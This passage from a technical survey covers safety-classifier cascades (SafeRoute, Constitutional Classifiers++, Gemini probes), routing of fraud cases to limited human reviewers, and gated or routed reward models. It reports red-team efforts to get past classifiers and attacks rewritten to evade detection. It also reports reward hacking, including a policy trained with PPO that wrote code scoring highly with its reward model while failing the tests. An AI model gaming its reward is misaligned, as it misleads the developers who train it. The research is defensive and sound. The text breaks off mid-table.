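| First filter | Share passed on | Harmful exchanges it misses | Cost per exchange | Accuracy of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes nothing on | 0 percent | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9 percent |
| Works as intended | 5.1 percent | 20 | 3.5 | 95.0 percent |
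| Passes everything on | 100 percent | 0 | 51 | 0.1 percent |

The useless filter is the most accurate of the three. Accuracy is also a poor measure of the whole cascade. If the second stage catches 95 percent of the harmful exchanges it sees and wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of the benign ones, the cascade misses 69 harmful exchanges and refuses 250 benign ones. It is then 99.97 percent accurate, only 0.07 percentage points better than a system that never refuses. If the second stage wrongly refused 2 percent, the cascade would make 1,068 errors, while the system that never refuses would make 1,000. Training that counts all errors equally would then favour never refusing. The same bias towards the most common label made routers choose the smallest language model for nearly every query.

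The share of traffic passed on isn't a reliable check either. A filter that picked 5.1 percent of exchanges at random would give the second stage its normal load but pass on only 51 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. The failure would show up as a drop in the harmful share of what the second stage receives, from 1.9 to 0.1 percent. The most direct check is to measure recall on exchanges known to be harmful. Measuring recall on live traffic takes many audits because harmful exchanges are rare.

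Statistical guarantees can have the same weakness. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a prediction set, which contains every answer the model can't rule out at a chosen error rate $\alpha$. A stage returns its answer only if the set contains exactly one. With K stages, the accepted set contains the right answer with probability at least $1 - K\alpha$, which is 90 percent for two stages and an $\alpha$ of 5 percent. But this is an average over all inputs. In the example, a filter whose set always contained just "harmless" would be right 99.9 percent of the time, so a safety cascade needs a separate guarantee for harmful exchanges.

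### SafeRoute and the shortage of hard examples

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to decide when to use a large safety classifier instead of a small one. They used Llama-Guard-3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and defined an example as hard if the small model was wrong and the large one right. On the WildGuardMix test set of 1,689 requests with responses, the small model had an F1 score of 0.670 and the large one 0.709. An oracle router that used the large model only for the hard examples, 5.27 percent of the set, scored 0.815.

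A router that classified every example as easy would therefore be right about 95 percent of the time. To keep the router from learning to do this, Lee and colleagues had a language model write seven paraphrases of each training example, and labelled each paraphrase by comparing both classifiers' outputs with the correct answer. They also filled each training batch with roughly equal numbers of hard and easy examples. Balancing the labels had not been enough for the language model routers that collapsed onto the smallest model, because their input features contained little useful information. SafeRoute's router uses a better feature, the small classifier's final hidden state, which reflects what that classifier has detected in the input. When Lee and colleagues used features from a separate text encoder instead, the router overfitted severely.

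The small classifier's confidence is a poorer guide because it contains no information about the large one. The small model might be equally unsure about two exchanges when the large model would classify only one of them correctly. Across six test sets, SafeRoute identified hard examples with an average F1 of 0.505, compared with 0.346 for a rule that deferred to the large model whenever the entropy of the small model's verdict exceeded 0.5.

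Correcting the small model's confidence slowed this rule and barely improved its F1. Lee and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant chosen to make its probabilities more realistic, but kept the entropy threshold at 0.5. Many more exchanges then exceeded the threshold and went to the large model. On the WildGuardMix prompts, processing time rose from 30.9 to 43.3 seconds, close to the 50.8 seconds for the large model alone, while F1 rose from 0.764 to 0.769. SafeRoute reached an F1 of 0.785 in 25.2 seconds. Anyone who recalibrates a classifier in a cascade should therefore choose the threshold again.

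SafeRoute sent 19.7 percent of examples to the large model on average and reached an average F1 of 0.755. That is well above the small model's 0.672 and about equal to the large model's 0.750. (These figures are from a corrected version of the paper, for which Lee and colleagues reran every experiment after fixing an input error.)

However, SafeRoute did not always catch more harmful content than the small model. On the WildGuardMix exchanges, it missed 35.5 percent of the harmful ones, compared with 33.7 percent for the small model and 37.9 percent for the large one. Its F1 was higher because it raised fewer false alarms, which increased precision from 0.678 to 0.843. On three other test sets, its recall was 2 to 4 points higher than the small model's.

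Precision would also be far lower on real traffic. In WildGuardMix, 17 percent of exchanges are harmful, and SafeRoute wrongly flags about 2.4 percent of the benign ones. If only 0.1 percent of exchanges were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 645 harmful exchanges and 24,000 benign ones per million, for a precision of 2.6 percent. A system with this many false alarms could pass flagged exchanges to another check, but it couldn't refuse them all.

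Lee and colleagues also found that a router that is better at recognising hard examples doesn't necessarily make a better cascade. Using features from either of two later layers of the small model, instead of its last layer, raised the router's F1 to 0.527 and 0.566. But these routers sent only about 11 percent of examples to the large model, and the cascade's F1 fell to 0.733 and 0.738. Missing a hard example always gives a wrong verdict, while an unnecessary call to the large model usually just takes time.

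### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using synthetic examples generated from a written list of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised compute use by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reduced both with a cascade.

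They first replaced the separate classifiers for requests and responses with a single "exchange classifier" that reads both together. It was harder to fool but used 50 percent more compute. They then put a classifier that used about a third as much compute in front of it. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because the system sent flagged exchanges, about 10 percent of traffic, to the exchange classifier instead of refusing them.

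The first stage still used most of the compute. The second stage used about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 times as much, so the first stage accounted for about 77 percent of the total. Reducing the first stage's compute would therefore save more than making it more selective. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the internal activations that the protected model already produces when it writes a response. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

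In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second stage, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The classifier scores each of these exchanges, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. During a month of running in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 percent of the exchanges it received.

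Anthropic paid people to try to get past each system, to find what the classifiers missed. The table counts a flaw as high-risk if a single method produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Compute is relative to the previous generation, which is set to 100.

| System | Traffic passed on | Compute | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
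|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | No cascade | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 percent |
| Exchange classifier | No cascade | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 percent |
| Two classifiers | 10 percent | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 percent |
| Probe and classifier | 5.5 percent | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 percent |

The compute figures are consistent with each other. In the cascade of two classifiers, the second stage used about 6.4 of the 27.8 units, or 23 percent. Passing on 5.5 percent of traffic instead of 10 reduces this to 3.5 units, and the probe adds almost no compute. The cascade accounts for only part of the drop from 150 to 27.8 units, because a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier produced a threefold reduction by itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at about 1 percent of the compute used to run Claude Opus 4.

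The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent, to about 0.05 percent. That is about a third lower than the 0.073 percent that Cunningham and colleagues give for the previous generation. The cascade of two classifiers refused slightly less often than the final system.

The evidence on misses is encouraging but limited. One flaw in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, is the lowest rate in the table. But if flaws turn up at random, a count of one is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand, above the 0.019 measured for the previous generation. No one found a method that worked on all eight questions, though experts outside the paid programme eventually found one for the cascade of two classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools. These rates don't measure the share of harmful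 exchanges that get through in live traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues don't report.

Detection improved when the probe's score was combined with the classifier's, because the two tend to make different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Some other cascades lack this advantage. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the decision model Jev judged pairs of answers and passed the uncertain ones to a language model. When Jev was highly confident but wrong, the language model made the same error in 80 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the test set, so deferring those cases would have corrected few of them. The cascade could save money, but it could hardly be more accurate than the language model alone.

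A cascade can also end in something milder than a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a system that sends a request to Claude Opus 5 when a safety classifier fires. Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Claude Fable 5, so it can give less help to someone with harmful aims, while a user with a legitimate question still gets an answer. According to a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95 percent of sessions at Fable's launch involved no such fallback. The remaining share, up to 5 percent, is far higher than a 0.05 percent refusal rate, although the first figure counts sessions and the second counts queries. The classifiers can be more sensitive because a false alarm does less harm when the user still gets an answer.

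### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini, but the paper's cascade results come from test sets.

The deferral rule has two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts that score between the two to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify. A very high score is therefore enough to label a prompt harmful without a second check, whereas Anthropic's system always consults its classifier before refusing.

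Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on one ordinary set and one attack set, using a weighted average of error rates with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 5 for missed attacks. They calculated each rate within its own class, so the rarity of attacks doesn't reduce the effect of misses on the average. A probe that flagged nothing would have a weighted error of 5/55, or 9.1 percent, whereas the share of all exchanges it misclassified in the million-exchange example would be 0.1 percent.

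The table shows how the probe and Flash performed separately, in percent.

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 26.3 | 13.5 |
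| Missed attacks, rewritten by a language model to avoid detection | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Weighted test error | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. It also does better in some rows, so each model can correct some of the other's errors. A cascade that sent about 8 percent of prompts to Flash had a lower weighted error than either model alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8 percent of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them if they were equally long, so the two figures probably describe different thresholds, or the deferred prompts were shorter than average. The error bars for most settings overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. Many attacks still get past both models, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods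 do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

Past the best setting, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error, so passing everything on can make a cascade less accurate as well as more expensive. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a similar pattern in a cascade of three judges that looked for false statements in language models' answers. For three of the five types of error, accuracy was highest when the first judge passed on 20 to 30 percent of items. For a fourth, passing on any of the tested shares lowered accuracy. The first judge was the strongest overall, so the items it was unsure about went to weaker judges. The best share to pass on depends on the type of error, so a single threshold may not suit every type.

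## Assigning fraud reviews to people with limited capacity

In learning to defer, a model either decides a case itself or passes it to one of several human reviewers, taking into account the kinds of mistakes each reviewer makes. If one reviewer is better than everyone else, sending that person almost every case may give the most accurate results. But people can review only so many cases a day, so the system also has to decide which of those cases to assign elsewhere.

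### Choosing whoever is most likely to be right

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces learning to defer to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2018. Earlier systems passed a case to a person whenever the model was unsure, regardless of whether the person would do better.

Let $h(x)$ be the model's decision on case $x$, $m_j$ reviewer j's decision and $y$ the correct one. The router sets $r(x)$ to 0 if the model should decide and to j if reviewer j should. Training aims to minimise the expected number of errors by whoever decides:

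$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] + \sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]\,\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]\Big]$$

The best rule assigns each case to the model or reviewer most likely to judge it correctly. If the model gives an 85 percent probability that a bank application is legitimate, and two reviewers have 80 and 90 percent chances of judging it correctly, the second reviewer should decide.

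This rule treats every case separately, so it can't limit anyone's workload. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when the average was 50. They also found that ordinary training tends to overuse a few reviewers and leave the rest idle. Adding a penalty for missing a target share of cases didn't reliably help. With a target of 20 percent for the model, a penalty weight of 1 gave it no cases and a weight of 50 gave it all.

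### Two reviewers with two places each

Suppose Ana and Ben have four cases to review, and each has time for two. The table shows each reviewer's probability of deciding each case correctly.

| Case | Ana | Ben | Ana's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

Without limits, Ana would take cases 1, 2 and 3, and the expected number of correct decisions would be 3.45. If each reviewer can take only two cases, Ana should give up case 1, where her advantage over Ben is smallest, even though it is the case she is most likely to get right. Ben then takes cases 1 and 4, and the expected number falls to 3.40.

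The limit therefore reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.05 per four cases, or 12.5 per 1,000. A manager could compare that with the cost of more of Ana's time. Giving Ana a third place would add 0.05 correct decisions per four cases, and a fourth would add nothing more. Taking away one of her two places would reduce the number by 0.20, because case 3 would go to Ben.

Assigning cases in order of arrival does worse. Ana would take cases 1 and 2 and reach her limit, so case 3 would go to Ben. The total would be 3.25, so assigning by arrival would do three times as much damage as the limit itself.

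Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best rule under capacity limits subtracts a fixed penalty for each reviewer from that reviewer's accuracy and picks the highest result. In this example, any penalty between 0.05 and 0.20 for Ana gives the best assignment. These penalties are the dual variables that a balancing bias approximates in a mixture-of-experts layer. With two reviewers, the rule gives one of them the cases where that person's advantage is largest, up to the limit, even if that person is better at every case.

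### Why more reviewers can make training worse

Adding a reviewer often lowers accuracy in practice, even though it can't lower the best achievable accuracy, because the router could ignore the new reviewer. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains why this happens when one network learns both to classify cases and to choose reviewers.

A common training loss treats the possible labels and the reviewers as options in a single softmax. For each training case, it rewards the correct label and every reviewer who was right. The network therefore learns to give label $y$ the probability

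$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 + \sum_j \text{Acc}_j(x)}$$

where $\text{Acc}_j(x)$ is reviewer j's chance of being right. Suppose an application has an 80 percent chance of being legitimate and a 20 percent chance of being fraudulent. With one reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time, the two labels get targets of 0.42 and 0.11. With eight such reviewers, they get 0.10 and 0.02. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 0.32 to 0.07, so it is harder to learn from limited data.

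Liu and colleagues measured the effect on photographs of dogs, using simulated reviewers who each knew certain breeds. Increasing the number of reviewers from four to 20 raised the system's error rate from 42.7 to 48.0 percent, although the team as a whole had become more capable. On MiceBone, an image dataset with recorded labels from real people, increasing the number from two to eight raised the error rate from 15.2 to 16.7 percent.

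Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the highest-scoring reviewer among those who were right on each case. With eight reviewers on MiceBone, this reduced the error rate to 13.4 percent. However, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, show that PiCCE lowers the scores of all the other reviewers who were right. A reviewer who starts with a slightly higher score gets the reward, which raises that score further and leads to more rewards. This is much like the loop behind routing collapse, except that the reviewers' skills stay the same and only the router's estimates change.

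In a simulated test with a rare specialist, the router trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that other reviewers also got right. A router trained with the loss of Montreuil and colleagues, which estimates each reviewer's accuracy separately, chose the specialist 99.4 percent of the time. On photographs labelled by real people, the difference was much smaller, and system accuracies were about 95.6 and 96.2 percent. But that was a weak test of choosing between people, because each "reviewer" was a position in a list of labels, and different people filled that position for different images.

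### A team of nine simulated fraud analysts

Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, avoided this problem by training the classifier and the model of the reviewers separately. They also argue that joint training leaves the classifier weak on the cases likely to be passed to reviewers, so it would do badly on a day when few reviewers were available.

Alves and colleagues used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. About 1.1 percent were fraudulent. An alert model screened the applications, and only the flagged ones went to the nine analysts and a second classifier. They set the alert model to flag either 5 or 15 percent of legitimate applications. At the 5 percent setting, it caught 52 percent of the fraud in later months, so even perfect assignment of the alerts couldn't have caught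 the other 48 percent.

The analysts were simulated, and each had a different probability of error on each application, depending on the application's details and the alert model's score. To create a realistic history, Alves and colleagues sent each past alert to one analyst at random, which gave about 2,900 decisions per analyst. Many earlier methods needed every reviewer's decision on every training case, which companies rarely have.

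Their system, DeCCaF, uses this history to train a single model that predicts whether a given analyst would decide correctly on a given application. Pooling the data lets the model learn what all analysts find difficult, as well as how they differ. Training gives more weight to costlier errors.

DeCCaF then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once. It gives each alert to one decision-maker, fills each analyst's capacity, and seeks the highest total predicted probability of correct decisions. Ana and Ben faced the same problem with fewer people and cases. An ideal balancer also solves this problem for tokens and experts, except that the analysts' limits can differ. Finding the exact optimum can take a very long time, so a general-purpose solver returns the best assignment it finds within a time limit. Raising the limit above 60 seconds did not significantly improve the results.

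DeCCaF applies the limits only when it assigns cases, so a company can change them for holidays or new shifts without retraining anything. Unlike load balancing in a mixture-of-experts model, limiting an analyst's workload doesn't help anyone learn, and it can only lower the best predicted total. The limit has to hold every day, because a workload that is even over a month could still include days when an analyst gets more cases than they can review.

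Alves and colleagues compared DeCCaF with four alternatives: rejecting every flagged application, letting the classifier decide them all, assigning them at random within the capacity limits, and a "one-vs-all" method. The one-vs-all method trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each application to the analyst with the highest score, or to the next best if that analyst has no capacity left.

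The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts, where one missed fraud costs 1. The second column shows how many wrongly rejected legitimate applications cost as much as one missed fraud.

| Legitimate applications flagged | Wrong rejections per missed fraud | Reject all | Classifier only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
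| 5 percent | 17.5 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5 percent | 3.5 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15 percent | 88 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15 percent | 17.5 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15 percent | 3.5 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4 percent, which is close to the average gap between DeCCaF and the one-vs-all method. The average reduction relative to random assignment is about 13 percent. They ran each scenario 25 times with different histories and limits, and DeCCaF was significantly better than every alternative in five of the six scenarios. In the first row's scenario, it beat the one-vs-all method in only 52 percent of runs and random assignment in 56 percent.

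The one-vs-all method was no better than random assignment in three scenarios, so modeling each analyst isn't enough by itself. DeCCaF differs from that method in two ways. It uses a pooled model, and it assigns whole batches. Alves and colleagues credit the pooled model, but they didn't test the two changes separately. In the example with Ana and Ben, better assignment alone raised the total from 3.25 to 3.40.

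The results from the two scenarios with the lowest penalty for false alarms also suggest that the gain didn't always come from knowledge of individual analysts. In both scenarios, neither method could predict better than chance which cases an analyst would get right. Yet DeCCaF's largest percentage gain over the one-vs-all method, about 15 percent, was in one of them. That gain may have come from choosing suitable alerts for the classifier, whose accuracy was easier to predict.

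The experiment also gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts, the same share as each analyst, to test how well the methods distribute work. A real company could let its classifier decide as many alerts as it liked, so its savings might be quite different.

### Tests with real people's decisions

Later studies have used real people's decisions, but mostly by replaying recorded labels. Nguyen and colleagues set upper and lower limits on each reviewer's share of the cases during training and tested their method on three medical image datasets labeled by human annotators. Wu and colleagues paired one person's recorded labels of noisy photographs with a neural network. Using the image to choose between the person and the network gave fewer errors than random assignment at every division of work they tried.

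Their system learns the reviewers' accuracy and adjusts their penalties as it assigns cases. For a reviewer who should get 20 percent of cases, it keeps a running total that rises by 0.8 when the reviewer receives a case and falls by 0.2 when someone else does, but never drops below zero. The penalty is half of this total, which the system subtracts from the reviewer's estimated accuracy. This works much like a balancing bias, and it enforces a long-run share instead of a strict daily maximum.

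Replayed labels can't show how people respond to the assignments themselves. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7 percent of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7 percent in the late morning. Overloading an expert in a neural network slows it down without making it less accurate, but a tired person may make more mistakes on every case.

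*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) therefore models a reviewer's accuracy as a function of how many cases they have already handled. Mou and colleagues instead use a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs, to track whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right. In their tests, this was more accurate than ignoring time, but the reviewers were simulated, and only some followed accuracy curves from real annotators.

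To account for waiting time, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each case in the review queue, so the system accepts more of the model's answers when the queue is long. In a test on medical questions, the penalty was essential when reviewers couldn't keep up and made no difference otherwise.

### Cases a reviewer never sees

The random history in the fraud experiment gave every analyst a fair sample of alerts, but analysts no longer get one once DeCCaF starts assigning cases. Suppose many cases of the same four kinds arrive, and Ana gets only kinds 2 and 3 while Ben gets only kinds 1 and 4. Both will be right 85 percent of the time, so their records will look equally good. On a random sample of all four kinds, however, Ana would be right about 84 percent of the time and Ben only 72.5 percent.

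The system also can't use their records to correct a wrong estimate. If Ben improves and would now be right on 95 percent of kind 3 cases, the system will still use the old figure of 60 percent, because he never sees those cases. Unlike a neglected expert in a neural network, Ben may already have the skill, but the system has no evidence of it.

Limits on workload help a little. Wu and colleagues found that using the current best estimates worked about as well as deliberately exploring, probably because the required shares kept cases going to everyone. But Ben could still receive his required share without getting any cases of kind 3.

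Fatigue makes the missing evidence more of a problem. The system of Mou and colleagues keeps a reviewer's last observed result until that reviewer gets another case. If a tired reviewer makes a mistake and the system stops sending them cases, it will have no new result showing that they have recovered after lunch, although it may have learned from its training data when people usually recover.

Saketos and colleagues have the opposite gap, because they learn the correct answer only when a reviewer checks a case. If the model gets a few lucky answers at some confidence level, the system could stop sending cases at that level for review, much as a router can abandon a good model after one unlucky result. To prevent this, their method uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until it has enough checked answers, so it keeps sending some cases for review.

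Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving each analyst randomly selected cases. This would provide new training data and a fairer way to judge analysts, since a very skilled one might otherwise get the hardest cases and appear to be getting worse. For Ana and Ben, assigning all the cases at random would give an average of 3.125 correct decisions out of four, compared with 3.40 for the best assignment. Doing this for 5 percent of batches would cause about 3.4 extra errors per 1,000 cases.

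## Reward models weighted or chosen by a gate

A reward model scores a language model's responses during training, so developers don't have to ask people to judge every response. It learns from pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The usual loss, named after Bradley and Terry, models the probability that people prefer the first response as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write responses that score highly.

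A single score doesn't show which standard the reward model applied. A response may score 0.8 because it is helpful or because it is long, and in the second case the policy learns to be long-winded. This is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated text as typical signs. Developers can score several qualities separately and let a gate weight them, or keep several reward models and let a router choose one. However, the gate can neglect a quality that matters, and the router can neglect a reward model that matters.

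### Nineteen scores and a gate in ArmoRM

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. A gate reads the prompt $x$ and gives each rating a weight $g_i(x)$. The weights are never negative and sum to one. The final score for a response $y$ is

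$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x, y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x, y)\big)$$

Ignoring the length correction, suppose one response to a dangerous request scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 0.9. If the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, the dangerous response wins by 0.74 to 0.34. With the weights reversed, the refusal wins by 0.76 to 0.26.

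Wang and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted one linear layer to predict the 19 ratings from that model's last hidden state. The ratings came from eight datasets that each covered only some of the qualities, so they left missing ratings out of the loss. They then froze the linear layer too and trained only a single scaling factor and the gate, a small network that takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt as input. This stage used the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million preference pairs and took less than ten minutes on one GPU.

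The length correction is necessary because most of the ratings rise with verbosity, and the gate can't cancel this shared preference without negative weights, which it can't use. Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had zero rank correlation with the verbosity rating on a reference dataset. This removes the preference for length on average over that dataset, but not necessarily for every kind of prompt.

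The table shows how often, in percent, each of three versions picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, a test for reward models. The overall score gives the older test sets half weight.

| | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, same base model | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |
| 19 ratings, fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
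| 19 ratings, gate | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |

The fixed weights came from the same training set-up, so the last two rows isolate the effect of adapting the weights to the prompt. The 4.1-point gain comes from hard chat and reasoning, and the changes in the other three categories nearly cancel each other out.

Wang and colleagues didn't report how the gate distributes its weight over the 19 ratings. Safety accuracy was 2 points higher with the gate than with fixed weights, so the results give no reason to think that the gate gave safety too little weight. *reward-lens* (2026) later examined how deep in the network a preference between two responses appears. In a reward model with a single score, the preference appeared about 90 percent of the way through. In ArmoRM it appeared earlier on average, and the depth varied much more between pairs, which *reward-lens* attributes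 to the gate. This is indirect evidence that the gate's weights depend on the prompt, but it doesn't show which ratings get the weight.

### Fixed rules in Meta's mixture of judges

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) at Meta used fixed rules instead of a learned gate. Their system sorts prompts into five categories, and the rules assign each category a reward model and a set of judges. Mathematics and programming prompts get a general helpfulness reward model and a judge that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. Prompts with harmful intent get a safety reward model and a safety classifier. In general chat, one judge checks for needless refusals and another for factual errors.

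The judges act as constraints, not as further scores to average. In one version of the method, the reward for response $a$ to prompt $s$ is

$$R(s, a) = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(s, a) - r(s, \bar{a})\big) & \text{if every judge approves} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is a baseline response to the same prompt. A wrong solution to a mathematics problem therefore earns nothing, however much the reward model likes its style.

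Xu and colleagues compared this with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which used one reward model for all prompts. Both started from the same model and trained for 600 steps. The figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is for the version that did best at programming.

| | Starting model | PPO, one reward model | With judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, no examples in the prompt | 15 | 0.6 | 76 |
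| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 |
| MBPP (simple programs), no examples | 51 | 0.2 | 63 |
| MBPP, four examples | 57 | 62 | 62 |
| Competition mathematics | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 16 | 12 | 4 |

After PPO, the policy wrote almost no correct programs when the prompt contained no examples. It could still program, since it solved 66 percent of HumanEval problems when given four examples. It had probably learned to present its answers in a way that the reward model scored highly but that failed the tests.

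When Xu and colleagues removed all the judges and changed nothing else, zero-shot programming scores fell sharply after about 180 steps, much as they had under PPO. This run still chose the reward model by category, so choosing by category alone didn't prevent the hacking. Even with the judges, the version in the table gave more unsafe responses than the starting model. Another version reduced unsafe responses to 2 percent but refused 12 percent of harmless prompts.

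Because people set the rules, training cannot drive a judge's influence to zero. Prompts can still be sorted incorrectly, and if a harmful one ends up in general chat, the safety judge never checks the response.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports similar success with a simpler rule that counted rewards for good behaviour only when the answer was correct. This stopped an agent from raising its reward while its answers got worse. The rule worked because the measure of correctness gave partial credit. If nearly every attempt scores zero for correctness, the rule blocks the other rewards too, and the policy has nothing to learn from.

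### Learning which reward model to consult

An ensemble scores every response with several reward models and combines the scores. This reduces reward hacking, although *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that errors the models share can persist. Ensembling also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. In *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) instead chose one of four reward models for each batch of 16 prompts. They treated the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks an option and sees only the result of that pick.

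The bandit algorithm, LinUCB, estimates each reward model's value from features of the prompts, adds a bonus for models it has rarely tried on similar prompts, and picks the model with the highest total. The chosen model ranks the policy's responses, and the policy trains on those rankings. LinUCB then gets a higher reward if the policy's training loss is lower.

This feedback is limited because a low loss means that the policy could easily separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones, even if the preferences were wrong. For example, a reward model that always favoured the longer response might produce a low loss.

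The method still averaged 76.3 percent accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 74.9 for the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard, 74.7 for a random choice and 73.7 for averaging all four scores. Training took about half as long as with the averaged scores.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how often the bandit used each model. It chose Qwen for about half of the mathematics prompts, but used two others more for creative writing. On some tasks with long documents, it chose the least-used model less than 3 percent of the time. That isn't necessarily collapse, because the choices varied by task and that model was also the weakest on those tasks. They acknowledge that the method doesn't explicitly account for safety when it selects a model.

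Wu and Lu (2025) report in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that LinUCB often collapsed to a single reward model after a few batches, probably because it had few observations of each model and the prompts looked alike. They give no figures for this, so their result is hard to compare with the varied use that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

The paper's own method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model for each pair of responses. It first learns from about 50,000 pairs with known preferences. All four reward models have run on these pairs, so it starts with feedback on every model for each pair. During policy training, it keeps a range of plausible values for each reward model, draws one value at random from each range and picks the model with the highest draw. This means that models whose values are uncertain are sometimes chosen too. It then updates only the chosen model's range, again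 using the policy's loss.

The table shows the results in percent. The first column comes from a simulation on 2,939 pairs with known preferences. The AlpacaEval-2 column gives the share of comparisons the trained policy won against the policy before this training, and the last two columns give accuracy after separate training runs.

| | Correct preferences | AlpacaEval-2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
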